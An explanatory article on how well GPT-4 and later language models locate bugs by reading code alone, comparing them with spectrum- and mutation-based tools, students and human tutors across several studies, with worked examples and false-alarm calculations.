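# Finding bugs by reading code: how far GPT-4 got without running programs, and what later language models do

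## What fault localisation is and how tools did it before language models

Fault localisation is the part of debugging in which a programmer or tool identifies the line or function that makes a program misbehave. It happens after someone notices a problem and normally before anyone can fix it. Before language models, the best-studied automatic tools ran the program and compared what happened in failing tests with what happened in passing ones. With a large language model, which produces text and code by predicting what comes next, a user can instead paste in source code, perhaps add a description of its purpose, and ask where the bug is, without running anything. This is the code-only setting, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the first model on which many researchers tried it.

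### Detecting, localising, repairing

Take a function that should count the positive numbers in a list.

```
1  n = 0
2  for x in items:
3      if x >= 0:
4          n = n + 1
5  return n
```

Line 3 should read `x > 0`, because zero is not a positive number. Fault detection means deciding whether the code contains a fault, so "yes" is a complete answer. Fault localisation means finding where the fault is in code that somebody knows or suspects to be faulty, and here the answer is "line 3". Repair means producing a version that works.

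A score on one of these tasks is limited evidence of skill at the others, though people often treat them as the same. Somebody who answers "yes, there is a bug" and then points at line 1 has detected the fault but failed to localise it. The chance of guessing correctly also differs. If half the programs in a detection test are faulty, tossing a coin gets 50%, whereas picking a line at random in this function gets 20%.

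A test suite can grade repairs automatically, but a repair that passes doesn't show that the programmer found the fault. A programmer who wrongly blames line 4, and rewrites it to add 1 only when `x` is not zero, still ends up with a correct program. Another programmer might add a special case that returns 0 for the list [0], which passes a test on [0] but still miscounts [0, 5]. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) give both reasons for measuring localisation directly, and note that most studies of debugging agents (language models that can call tools) measure only repair.

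All of this assumes that line 3 is wrong, but we can't tell that from the five lines alone. If the function were meant to count the numbers that are not negative, the same code would be correct. Code can only be wrong relative to a specification, a statement of what the program is supposed to do. The specification can be a paragraph of English, a formula, or a set of tests. Each test gives the right answer for only one input.

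When nobody supplies a specification, the reader has to guess one from names and conventions. *Large Language Models in Fault Localisation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a prompt that requires such a guess. The model is given a function without a description and has to state what the function is for, then list up to five suspicious lines. One example is a Java method that classifies triangles by the lengths of their sides and rejects a triangle as invalid if two sides add up to less than the third. GPT-4 picked out that condition because it accepts sides of 1, 2 and 3, which make only a flat line. Most people who know some geometry would agree with GPT-4, but its answer rests on a guess that the programmer wanted to exclude flat triangles. If the programmer wanted to allow them, the answer would be a false alarm, which is a report of a fault in correct code or at a place that is not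 faulty.

Tools and models usually return a ranked list of suspect lines, so researchers mostly grade them by Top-N, the number or share of faults for which a faulty line is among the first N suggestions. Top-1 counts a fault only if the first suggestion is right. Top-5 allows up to four wrong suggestions before the right one, which may be a fair picture of a developer working down a list, but it doesn't measure how many of those wrong suggestions the developer had to read. Scores also depend heavily on how much code is being searched. A Top-5 hit is much harder to get in a file of two thousand lines than in a five-line function, where any complete ranking scores one, even a random ranking.

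### Ranking lines by test results

Spectrum-based fault localisation (SBFL) takes its specification from the tests. The tool runs every test and records two things: which lines the test executed, and whether it passed. (The record of executed lines is the "spectrum".) It then gives each line a suspiciousness score, which is high if failing tests tend to execute the line and passing tests tend not to, and sorts the lines by score. There are many formulas for the score. Wu and colleagues chose two that had done best in earlier research, and the better known of them is Ochiai:

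$$\text{Ochiai}(\text{line}) = \frac{e_f}{\sqrt{(e_f + n_f)(e_f + e_p)}}$$

Here $e_f$ is the number of failing tests that execute the line, $n_f$ is the number of failing tests that do not execute it, and $e_p$ is the number of passing tests that execute it. So $e_f + n_f$ is the number of failing tests, and $e_f + e_p$ is the number of tests that execute the line. The formula is the geometric mean of the share of failing tests that execute the line and the share of tests executing the line that fail. A score of 1 means that every failing test executes the line and no passing test does.

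Suppose the counting function has four tests. It returns the right answers for [2, 3], [-1] and [-2, -3] (2, 0 and 0), but for [0] it returns 1 instead of 0.

| Line | [2, 3] passes | [-1] passes | [-2, -3] passes | [0] fails | $e_f$ | $n_f$ | $e_p$ | Ochiai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: set n to 0 | runs | runs | runs | runs | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2: loop over the items | runs | runs | runs | runs | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
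| 3: test the item (faulty) | runs | runs | runs | runs | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 4: add 1 to n | runs | – | – | runs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 5: return n | runs | runs | runs | runs | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |

Line 4, which is correct, ranks first with a score of 1/√2, or 0.71. The faulty line 3 ties with lines 1, 2 and 5 at 1/√4, or 0.50. These four lines share places two to five, so line 3 has an average rank of 3.5, which misses both Top-1 and Top-3. A reader who knows what the function is for sees the error at once.

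Wu and colleagues make the usual complaint about SBFL, that it is only as good as its tests. Better tests help only a little here. Adding an empty list, which passes and executes lines 1, 2 and 5 without reaching line 3, lowers those three lines' scores to 0.45 and leaves line 3 alone in second place. But no test can lift line 3, the faulty line, above line 4, which is correct. The function gives a wrong answer only when the list contains a zero, and a zero always sends execution through both lines, so every failing test counts equally against them. Every passing test that reaches line 4 has also gone through line 3, so line 4 always scores at least as high. A faulty condition causes failures by sending execution to other code, and SBFL picks up that code rather than the condition.

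Mutation-based fault localisation (MBFL) comes closer to showing whether a line causes a failure. *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The tool finds the lines that failing tests execute and makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small edit to one of those lines, such as changing a plus sign to a minus or `>=` to `>`. It then runs the tests on every mutant and notes which results change. A line is suspicious if editing it changes the results of failing tests but not those of passing tests.

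The version that Wu and colleagues used applies the Ochiai formula again, but now counts tests whose output changes under the mutant. Each line gets the score of its most suspicious mutant. In the counting function, changing `>=` to `>` on line 3 alters the output only for [0], so line 3 scores 1. Changing the plus to a minus on line 4 alters the output for [0] and [2, 3], which gives 0.71. Line 3, the faulty line, therefore ranks first.

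That example suits the method unusually well, because one standard edit exactly undoes the fault. Real faults are often a missing check or a misunderstood requirement, which swapping operators won't fix. Wu and colleagues cite a comparison on Defects4J, a public collection of real, fixed bugs from open-source Java projects with their tests, in which Ochiai placed 156 faults in its top ten and the best mutation-based technique placed 129. Mutation-based methods had looked strong on older collections of seeded faults, which people put into working code on purpose so that their location is known. MBFL also takes a lot of computation, because every mutant needs its own run of the tests.

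Before GPT-4 appeared, researchers had also developed methods beyond these two families. SmartFL, a tool by Zeng and colleagues, combines analysis of the code with records of its execution to estimate the probability that each computed value is correct. According to Wu and colleagues, it ranked a faulty statement first for 21% of the Defects4J faults in its own evaluation, more than the spectrum-based and mutation-based methods did. A language model had to beat this modest rate on real Java code.

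A static analyser is a program that checks code by fixed rules or logical analysis without running it. Simple rules match patterns that are almost always mistakes, such as comparing a variable with itself. More ambitious analysers follow values through the program, for instance to find out whether text typed by a user can reach a database command unchecked. No analyser can answer such questions correctly for every program, so its designers have to accept missed faults, false alarms or both. A static analyser usually has no specification to check against and relies instead on general expectations, such as that programs should not crash, leak memory or allow unauthorised access. It would most likely report nothing on the counting function, because `x >= 0` is legal, ordinary code. Another kind of tool, the verifier, takes a formal specification and tries to prove that the code meets it. A verifier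 could expose the error if somebody first wrote, in logical notation, that the result must equal the number of items greater than zero, but most software has no such specification.

Xu and colleagues attribute the weakness of SBFL and MBFL to a lack of understanding of the code's context. In the worked example, both methods return the same scores whether the function is named `count_positive` or `f`, although a human reader can see what is wrong from the name alone.

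### Two ways to find a bug by reading

A language model might do better without running anything by recognising familiar patterns. OpenAI trained the base version of GPT-4 to predict the next word in documents, many of them from the public internet, which holds a great deal of code, bug reports and fixes. Functions that count positive numbers nearly always contain `> 0`, so a model that has learned what code usually looks like can pick out a `>= 0` in that position without working through what the function does. This is quick, and probably resembles what an experienced programmer does at first glance. It will go wrong where the code is unusual but correct, or where a comment or variable name is misleading. In the extreme case, the model may be recalling the very same bug and its fix from its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and it can inflate scores on any public collection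 of bugs.

The other way is to trace the execution step by step in text. For the list [0], n starts at 0. The first item is 0, which is greater than or equal to 0, so the condition holds, n becomes 1, and the function returns 1. The specification requires 0, so the step at line 3 should not have happened. Tracing does not depend on having seen similar code before, but it requires getting every step right and choosing an input that reveals the bug. A trace of [2, 3], for example, would not reveal it.

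*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a standard test of the tracing half. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the output it produces. A language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote about 102,000 functions, and the researchers removed any that needed heavy arithmetic or a long memory, so that a good programmer could do each remaining problem in a minute or so without notes. They then picked the 800 at random from those that remained. In output prediction, the model is given the function and the input and must give the output. In input prediction, it is given the function and the output and must find some input that produces that output.

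GPT-4 was the best of the twenty models in the original evaluation. It predicted 63% of outputs correctly when it had to answer directly, and 81% when it could write out its reasoning first. For inputs, the figures were 67% and 75%. The 18-point gain on outputs would make sense if GPT-4 really can trace programs in text but has little room to do so in a direct answer. Even with the steps written out, it got roughly one output in five wrong on programs chosen for being easy.

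Some of GPT-4's errors look a lot like the result of recognising a pattern instead of tracing the code. One function strips every "a" from the end of a string, then every "e". Given "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing, because the string ends in "e", and the second leaves "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if both letters had been removed. Another function appends items to a list while reading from it by position, counting from the end. As the list grows, each position refers to a different item. GPT-4 gave the answer that would be correct if the list had stayed the same length.

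Gu and colleagues also found that a model can get better at writing code without a similar improvement in following it. WizardCoder, which was made by training Code Llama further on GPT-style data, scored 73.2% on a well-known code-writing test, up from Code Llama's 53.7%. On CRUXEval, it did not do significantly better than Code Llama. A model's reputation for writing code is therefore weak evidence that it can trace code.

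CRUXEval is still in use; *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a clean view of the basic ability to follow execution. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) had later models answer directly. The best of these, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each predicted 71% of outputs correctly, only moderately better than GPT-4. Scores rose much further with reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Citing Lam and colleagues, Daxerer and colleagues report that these models predict 93 to 98% of outputs correctly from source code alone. That makes it less surprising that, in their own 2026 experiment, agents localised nearly every seeded fault in short programs without running them.

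Lam and colleagues also tried to separate tracing from reliance on surface cues by adding misleading comments to the CRUXEval functions. Comments don't affect what a program does, so a model that only traced the code would lose nothing. The 17 models that answered directly lost 12 percentage points on average. Replacing names with generic ones lowered scores by only 2 points on CRUXEval, where the functions are already named `f`, but by 8 points on a set of human-written programs with informative names. Writing out the reasoning reduced this sensitivity but didn't remove it. Most answers therefore probably mix tracing with surface cues, and a correct answer doesn't by itself show which of them produced it.

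CRUXEval tests one skill needed to find faults by reading, using very short functions with no bugs and no specification. A model could score 100% and still be poor at choosing an input that exposes a fault or working out what the programmer intended.

### GPT-4 and its present status

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 to paying ChatGPT users and, through a waiting list, to developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a demonstration the same day, aimed mainly at developers (Capelouto, 2023, *OpenAI’s GPT-4 demo shows it can do some truly impressive things*). It consisted of 25 minutes of live demos that included writing code (Willison, 2023, *GPT-4 Developer Livestream*). Wu and colleagues recall that OpenAI also showed at the launch that GPT-4 could find and fix faults when it had the program's code and its error log. An error log is the message and trace that a failing test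 prints, so somebody has to run the code to get one. GPT-4 was therefore not working from the code alone, and the difference matters because Wu and colleagues went on to find that error logs improved its accuracy on Defects4J.

GPT-4's context length limited nearly everything that researchers could ask of it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, gives a context length of 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words), which had to hold both the question and the answer. A few users had access to a version with 32,768 tokens, which OpenAI equated with about 50 pages, so the ordinary version held 12 or 13. The six Defects4J projects that Wu and colleagues used average between 6,722 and 64,538 lines of code each. Nobody could paste in a whole project of that size, so someone first had to choose an excerpt, and choosing one that contains the fault is already a good part of localising it.

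In the same announcement, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 made reasoning errors and could be "confidently wrong in its predictions", without double-checking its work when a mistake was likely. This suggests a risk of false alarms in fault localisation as much as missed bugs.

OpenAI no longer offers GPT-4. It removed the model from ChatGPT in 2025. For developers, OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the launch version closed on 26 March 2026, and that on 22 April the company set 23 October 2026 as the closing date for the June 2023 version and for GPT-4 Turbo, a successor under the same name. By mid-November, GPT-4 was no longer on the company's list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI says developers can in some cases arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Without such an arrangement, nobody outside the company can repeat a GPT-4 experiment. They can only check it using the answers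 the researchers saved. Wu and colleagues put ChatGPT's original responses on GitHub.

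## Three short C functions: GPT-4 against 964 students

In *Decoding Logic Errors*, MacNeil, Leinonen and colleagues (2023) used a simple test of fault-finding by reading. They planted one fault in each of three short C functions and compared GPT-4's answers with those of students learning to program. `LargestValue` returns the largest number in an array (a list of fixed length), `CountZeros` counts the zeros, and `AverageNegativeValues` averages the negative numbers. Each has a single loop, so they are about as hard as the counting function in the previous section.

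The researchers prepared four versions of each function, one correct and three with a deliberately added fault. An operator fault is a wrong symbol, such as `<` for `>`. An expression fault makes the code use the wrong value or formula, and an out-of-bounds fault makes it read past the end of the array. None of these is a syntax error, so a compiler would not report them.

The 964 students were taking a first-year C course that had already covered functions, loops and arrays. They saw all three functions, and for each one they wrote what they thought it was for and then listed any errors. They were told that the code might be correct. GPT-3 (OpenAI's text-davinci-003) and the launch version of GPT-4 received only the code and one of three prompts. The first prompt asked for all errors and bugs, "if any". The second asked for any issues, including "potential problems". The third repeated the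 first but began by telling the model to act as a highly intelligent computer scientist. Each model answered each prompt five times at each of two randomness settings, which gave 30 answers per model for each of the twelve versions of the code.

Four researchers graded the answers by hand. On faulty code, they accepted any answer that listed the seeded fault, whatever else it listed. This is more lenient than Top-5 because the list could be any length. On correct code, they accepted only answers that reported no bugs, including blank answers. The faulty versions therefore test localisation loosely, and the correct ones test only detection.

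### Results by type of fault

On faulty code, GPT-4 named the fault in 99.2% of its answers, GPT-3 in 87.3% and the students in 34.5%. On correct code the order reverses. The students were right 92.8% of the time, GPT-3 79.4% and GPT-4 only 42.2%. Averaging the study's published counts over the three functions gives this breakdown:

| Share of answers graded right | Operator fault | Expression fault | Out-of-bounds fault | Correct code |
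|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30% | 35% | 38% | 93% |
| GPT-3 | 100% | 95% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 21% |

The expression and out-of-bounds columns may be swapped, because the study's table numbers the faults without naming them, and the study lists these two in different orders elsewhere. If the labels are right, the students did best on the type of fault that GPT-3 missed most. The contrast is sharpest in `LargestValue`, where GPT-3 found the out-of-bounds fault in 8 of 30 answers, while 46% of students found it. GPT-4 had only three clear misses, all on out-of-bounds faults, one in each function.

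The students' 93% on correct code is less impressive than it looks because about three quarters of the answers behind it were blank. Without the blanks, their scores on the three correct functions were 80%, 90% and 60%. MacNeil and colleagues found no significant difference between versions in how often students left the answer blank, which suggests that students often did so because they had nothing to write rather than because they had checked the code and found it correct.

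The table puts GPT-4's accuracy on correct code at 21%, half the 42.2% given in the text. It lists GPT-4 as right in 19 of 30 answers on the correct `LargestValue` and none of the 30 on each of the other two functions, or 19 of 90 in total. The table may well be wrong. Its GPT-4 entries for the second and third functions are identical in all four versions, which looks like a copying error, and 42.2% is 38 of 90, the result if GPT-4 had also scored 19 on one of those two functions. If it had also caught the out-of-bounds fault in that function every time, the counts would match the other two averages in the text, 99.2% on faulty code and 85.0% overall. As printed, they give 98.9% and 79%.

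The study appeared at the Australasian Computing Education Conference in January 2024 as *Decoding Logic Errors* (MacNeil, Denny and colleagues, 2024). The abstract of that version gives no rates, so it doesn't settle which figure is right. On either figure, GPT-4 reported bugs in correct code more than half the time.

### What GPT-4 called a bug in correct code

MacNeil and colleagues print one answer in which GPT-4 lists six bugs in the correct version of `CountZeros`. Three are matters of style or context: the function has no comments, no prototype (a declaration that C programmers often put at the top of a file) and no lines including the standard libraries. Anyone who pastes in one function from a larger file will leave out the last two, and neither affects whether the function counts zeros. GPT-4 also reported that the function's name was in capitals "in the question" but not in the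 code. The prompts the researchers give contain no name apart from the one in the code, so GPT-4 seems to have invented this.

The other two reports are about problems that could occur when the program runs, and the researchers accept both as possible. One is that the function doesn't check for a null pointer, meaning a reference to no array. This is a real edge case, since a call with a null pointer and a positive length would probably crash. The other is that a very large array might make an integer overflow. That seems wrong, because a count of zeros can't exceed the length of the array, and if the length is an ordinary integer, as in the other two functions, the count fits in one too.

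So one answer contains a real edge case, some style remarks and at least one mistake. The grading does not distinguish between them, because an answer that reports any problem in correct code counts as wrong.

The "correct" versions of the other two functions also have edge cases. `AverageNegativeValues` divides the sum of the negative numbers by how many there are, without checking that there are any. Given the array [1, 2], it divides zero by zero, which on ordinary hardware returns the special value "not a number". Many programmers would call that a bug, but the study marked a model wrong for reporting it. This may be why GPT-3 reported a bug in 17 of 29 answers on this function, compared with only 1 of 60 on the correct versions of the other two. `LargestValue` reads the first item before checking that the array has one.

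The researchers supplied no specification to settle whether these are faults. A student in a first-year lab will probably assume that the array contains at least one negative number, but nothing available to GPT-4 showed whether the code was an exercise or part of a bank's software. Some of its false alarms are therefore disagreements about what the code has to handle. Even so, the researchers point out that a student whose program already works may find a list of minor errors demoralising, or try to fix things that don't need fixing.

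### How much an alarm is worth

Of the twelve versions in the study, nine were faulty. If correct functions are much more common than that, even a moderate rate of false alarms swamps the true ones. Let $p$ be the share of functions that are faulty, $s$ the share of faulty functions that set off an alarm, and $f$ the share of correct functions that do. The chance that a function with an alarm is really faulty is then

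$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose GPT-4 reads a thousand functions, of which 1 in 10 is faulty. It flags about 99 of the 100 faulty functions and 520 (57.8%) of the 900 correct ones, so 16% of its 619 alarms are true. Using the table's figure for correct code raises the false alarms to 710 and lowers that share to 12%. Flagging every function would give 10%, so an alarm from GPT-4 carried very little information. GPT-3 missed more faults but would do better on this measure, at about 32%.

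When GPT-4 reported no bugs, however, the code was nearly always correct. In the same thousand functions, it reports no bugs in about 380 correct ones and only one faulty one. A programmer could reasonably have used the launch version of GPT-4 to decide which functions not to look at again, at least for functions this short, but its bug reports were a much poorer guide to which ones to check first.

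The calculation counts every remark on correct code as a false alarm, including those about the null pointer and the division by zero. For a reader who cares about such cases, the share of true alarms would be higher.

### How far the prompts are to blame

Asking for "all errors" invites a long answer, and asking for potential problems, as the second prompt did, practically invites GPT-4 to mention the missing null check. The students had a more balanced instruction, with an explicit reminder that the code might be correct. MacNeil and colleagues don't break the results down by prompt, so we can't tell from the study how many of GPT-4's false alarms a different question would have prevented.

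The prompts can't be the whole cause, because GPT-3 received the same three and usually reported no bugs in correct code. The researchers suggest that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 more heavily to follow instructions, and that this made it go beyond what the user had asked. That fits the length of its answers, which averaged 129 words, compared with 54 for GPT-3 and 39 for the students. The researchers estimate that GPT-4 reported 0.8 more bugs per answer than GPT-3 and 1.7 more than the students.

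Better evidence about prompts comes from later models. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy solution. All their prompts contained the same requirement and code. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. Another also asked for a short explanation, and the longest asked the model to explain a "no" and fix the code. The longer prompts made the models reject more correct programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, calculates from Jin and Chen's results that going from the shortest prompt to the longest raised the share of correct programs rejected by 4 to 52 percentage points, and by 19 on average.

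None of these prompts is a request for a list of all errors, and none of the five models is the original GPT-4. But only the requested output changed between prompts, so the wording of a request can by itself cause false alarms. A request that presupposes a fault, such as "find the bug", seems likely to cause at least as many false alarms as a request for an explanation.

### Faulty programs from a Singapore school

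MacNeil and colleagues planted one fault in each faulty function, but beginners often make several mistakes at once. Sahai, Ahmed and Leong, in *Improving the Coverage of GPT for Automated Feedback on High School Programming*, used 6,294 real Python submissions from NUS High School in Singapore, of which 366 were incorrect. They gave GPT-4 each incorrect program with the assignment description and the tests the program passed and failed. They told GPT-4 that the student had made mistakes, and asked for a corrected program and a list of comments with line numbers. This should be easier than finding the mistakes from the code alone.

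GPT-4 did much worse here than on the C functions. The researchers sorted its comments by hand and found that it had correctly dealt with 656 errors and missed 125, or 16%. Of its 910 comments, 72% were valid, 14.8% were unnecessary, 9.0% were wrong, meaning the suggestion didn't work, and 4.1% were invented, with no connection to the program's actual errors.

One short program in the study converts a number to 16 binary digits and prints the result instead of returning it. GPT-4 correctly identified that the program should return the value. It also suggested a neater way to add the leading zeros, but the program already added them correctly, so the researchers classed that comment as unnecessary. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, also found the mistake, but it wrongly reported a missing colon. Invented comments made up 18% of GPT-3.5's output.

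The programs contained about two errors each, which probably explains part of the higher miss rate, because a model that finds one of two errors scores only half. The figures also depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as valid or unnecessary, which they admit is somewhat subjective.

More test results helped GPT-4 repair programs but barely improved its comments. Its first attempt passed all the tests for 74.9% of the programs, compared with 16.1% for Clara, an older repair tool that borrows pieces from correct submissions. When Sahai and colleagues ran each failed repair and sent back the results, allowing up to five attempts in all, GPT-4's success rate rose to 88.5%. The share of valid comments rose only from 72.0% to 72.4%, and the share of invented ones rose slightly, to 5.4%.

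The study has no figure for false alarms on correct programs, because the researchers used the 5,928 correct submissions only as reference solutions for Clara. Their data do give a real value for $p$, since 5.8% of submissions were incorrect. If GPT-4 had read every submission and behaved as it did on the C functions, fewer than 1 in 10 of its alarms would have been true.

A later study of student programs reported much better results, but GPT-4 itself did the grading, which deserves less trust than the human grading in the Singapore study. *Using Program Repair as a Proxy for Language Models’ Feedback Ability* (Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 370 faulty Python programs. According to GPT-4's grading, it named every issue in 99.2% of them and mentioned a non-existent one in only 2.4%. Some of the results are hard to believe. Gemma-7b, a small open model that could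 repair only a third of the programs, supposedly invented issues in 0.5% of its answers, a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo's. GPT-4 Turbo repaired only 66.5% of the programs, which is surprising if it understood almost perfectly what was wrong with them.

### Adding tests and a second model

In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) tried to filter out GPT-4's bad advice before it reached a student. Their method, GPT4Hints-GPT3.5Val, uses GPT-4 as a tutor and the weaker GPT-3.5 as a stand-in for the student.

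The system first runs the student's program and records a test that the program fails. It then asks GPT-4 for ten repaired versions, keeps those that pass every test, and selects the one closest to the student's code. Finally, GPT-4 receives the original program, the failing test, and the repaired program, and writes a detailed explanation of the bug and a one-sentence hint.

GPT-3.5 now tries to repair the student's program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. Call the numbers of successful repairs $n_1$ and $n_2$. The system accepts the hint only if

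$$n_2 \ge n_1 \quad\text{and}\quad (n_2 \ge 5 \ \text{ or } \ n_2 \ge n_1 + 3)$$

The explanation must not make GPT-3.5 worse at repairing the program, and it must either lead to a successful repair at least half the time or clearly raise its success rate. If the hint fails this test, the system starts again, and after three failures it gives the student no hint.

One student's program checked for palindromes by reversing a list and comparing it with the original, but the reversal changed the original too, so the two always matched. GPT-4 explained this correctly, and with its explanation GPT-3.5's successful repairs rose from 2 to 6. In another program, which merged two strings, GPT-4 misidentified the bug. GPT-3.5 had repaired that program eight times out of ten without the explanation but never with it, so the system rejected the hint.

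Phung and colleagues tested each stage on 79 faulty programs of three kinds. Two experienced tutors judged whether the hints were correct, informative and easy to understand, without giving away the answer. In the table, precision is the share of delivered hints that met all these criteria.

| Precision of the hints | Basic algorithms (25 programs) | Regular expressions (24) | Data analysis (30) |
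|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the task and code only | 66.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| With a failing test as well | 72.0% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| With a repaired program too | 82.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% |
| After the check by GPT-3.5 | 94.7% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Human tutors | 92.0% | 91.7% | 91.7% |

In the first row, GPT-4 had only the code and a specification. In that setting, the tutors also judged its longer explanations for the basic algorithms and found only 58% of them correct. These algorithms were ordinary beginners' exercises, such as finding a greatest common divisor. So the near-perfect score on the C functions doesn't carry over even to other short programs when the faults are real and the grader reads the whole explanation.

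The last stage matches the tutors' precision by withholding hints in the harder cases. The system gave hints for 76% of the basic programs, 88% of the regular-expression programs and 73% of the data-analysis programs, while the tutors gave one every time. Of the 25 basic programs, 19 received a hint, and 18 of those hints were good. Without the last stage, all 25 would have received a hint, and 20 or 21 of the hints would have been good. The stage removed more bad hints than good ones, but it also reduced the number of students who received useful help.

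Precision on the basic programs fell to 84.8% when GPT-4, a stronger checker, took the student's role. This happened because GPT-4 tended to repair the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong, so a successful repair was no evidence that the explanation was right.

The method requires a set of tests, and a failed test is enough to show, without GPT-4, that the program contains a fault. The method improves the explanation of known faults but does not reduce false alarms on correct code.

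### Newer models on correct code

Farrag repeated Jin and Chen's experiment in November 2026 with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, the models rejected 20.3% of the programs originally labeled correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in Jin and Chen's results.

Many of the remaining rejections turned out to be justified. For one of the three collections of programs, the code meant to check the solutions had never run the tests. Farrag excluded programs with doubtful labels, then looked for inputs that would expose faults in the programs the models still rejected, and found defects in 79 more. After these corrections, the models rejected 5.9% of correct programs with the longer prompt and 3.7% when asked only for a yes or no. They accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt.

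If 1 program in 10 were faulty, about 75% of the alarms from the yes-or-no prompt would be true, and 65% of those from the longer prompt, compared with 16% for GPT-4. Part of the improvement must come from the study design, because Farrag's models were given a written requirement and asked whether the code met it, while GPT-4 was given no specification and was asked to list errors. Farrag's models could also usually explain what was wrong. When they rejected a buggy program under the longer prompt, 93.1% of their repairs passed the tests. Other models, used as judges, found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted fault.

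In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), three Claude models reviewed patches, which are proposed changes to existing software. Of 27 rejections of patches that counted as correct, 18 named a real defect that the project's official fix shared, and 6 named some other real defect. Only one described a defect that doesn't occur, and the researchers couldn't verify the other two. In this small sample, the false alarms look much more like GPT-4's complaint about a null pointer than its complaint about capital letters.

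Not all current models have low false-alarm rates. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The highest rate is about the same as GPT-4's false-alarm rate on the C functions.

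## Real Java bugs: GPT-4 against tools that use tests

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on real faults, unlike the seeded ones in the student study. The faults came from six Java projects in Defects4J: a charting library (Chart), a JavaScript compiler (Closure), two general-purpose libraries (Lang and Math), a testing framework (Mockito) and a date and time library (Time). The researchers dropped versions that would not compile or that one of the competing tools couldn't handle, which left 195 faulty versions with 280 faulty functions in total.

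### Starting from the faulty function

For each fault, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the one function that contained the faulty lines, so it did not have to find the function itself. The prompt asked for "potential bugs" without saying that there was one. But every function in the experiment was faulty, so the experiment did not measure how often GPT-4 reports bugs in correct code.

The researchers restricted the competing tools to the same function, which makes the comparison fair but raises all the scores. In *SmartFL*, a different group (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran Ochiai, the spectrum-based formula from the worked example, on 835 Defects4J bugs without restricting it to the faulty function. Ochiai ranked a faulty statement first for 6% of the bugs. In the GPT-4 study, where it only had to rank the lines of the faulty function, it did so for 26%. The two sets of bugs differ, so the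 comparison is rough, but knowing the faulty function clearly helps a lot.

The researchers questioned GPT-4 about each function in two rounds. The first round, the code-only setting, used the prompt described earlier, which asks for up to five suspicious lines, most suspicious first, with a reason for each. In the second round, they continued the conversation by adding a failing test and its error log and asking GPT-4 to revise its list. If there was no log, they kept the first answer. They repeated both rounds five times and averaged the results, so the counts below have decimals.

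The researchers used GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website because it did better there than through OpenAI's interface for developers. In a trial on Chart's 21 functions, GPT-4 with error logs localised 12.4 faults through the website and 8 through the developer interface, although both were supposed to offer the same model. A programmer who built a debugging tool on the developer interface in 2023 may therefore have got worse results than the ones below.

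### What GPT-4 found without running anything

The table adds up the published results for the six projects. Both test-based methods use the Ochiai formula.

| Functions localised, of 280 | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum-based (SBFL) | 73 (26%) | 141 (50%) | 186 (66%) |
| Mutation-based (MBFL) | 51 (18%) | 143 (51%) | 177 (63%) |
| GPT-3.5, code only | 81.6 (29%) | 136.0 (49%) | 159.4 (57%) |
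| GPT-3.5 with test and error log | 88.0 (31%) | 146.0 (52%) | 167.2 (60%) |
| GPT-4, code only | 95.6 (34%) | 152.4 (54%) | 176.2 (63%) |
| GPT-4 with test and error log | 138.8 (50%) | 189.4 (68%) | 209.6 (75%) |

Given only the code, GPT-4 ranked a faulty line first for about a third of the functions. Ochiai used the project's test results but ranked a faulty line first for fewer functions. Counting the top five suggestions, Ochiai was ahead, with 186 functions to GPT-4's 176. Ochiai often ranks the faulty line near the top but not first, as in the counting example, where it ranked a correct line just above the faulty condition. Five lines may also be a large part of a single function.

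Top-N scoring is fairly generous here, because the 280 functions contain 528 faulty statements and finding any one of a function's faulty statements counts as a success.

GPT-3.5 was not far behind GPT-4 when given only the code. Adding the test and error log widened the gap, raising GPT-3.5's Top-1 score by 2 percentage points and GPT-4's by 15.

### SmartFL and the 46.9% lead

SmartFL was the strongest competitor at Top-1. It runs the tests, as SBFL does, but also records how the values in the program depend on one another. Wu, Liu and colleagues explain it with a small function much like this one:

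```
1  if a <= 2:        # should be a < 2
2      a = a + 1
3  return a <= 2
```

The function should return true for both test inputs, 1 and 2. It does for 1, but when the input is 2, the faulty condition lets line 2 raise `a` to 3, and the function returns false. Both tests execute all three lines, so every spectrum-based formula gives each line the same score.

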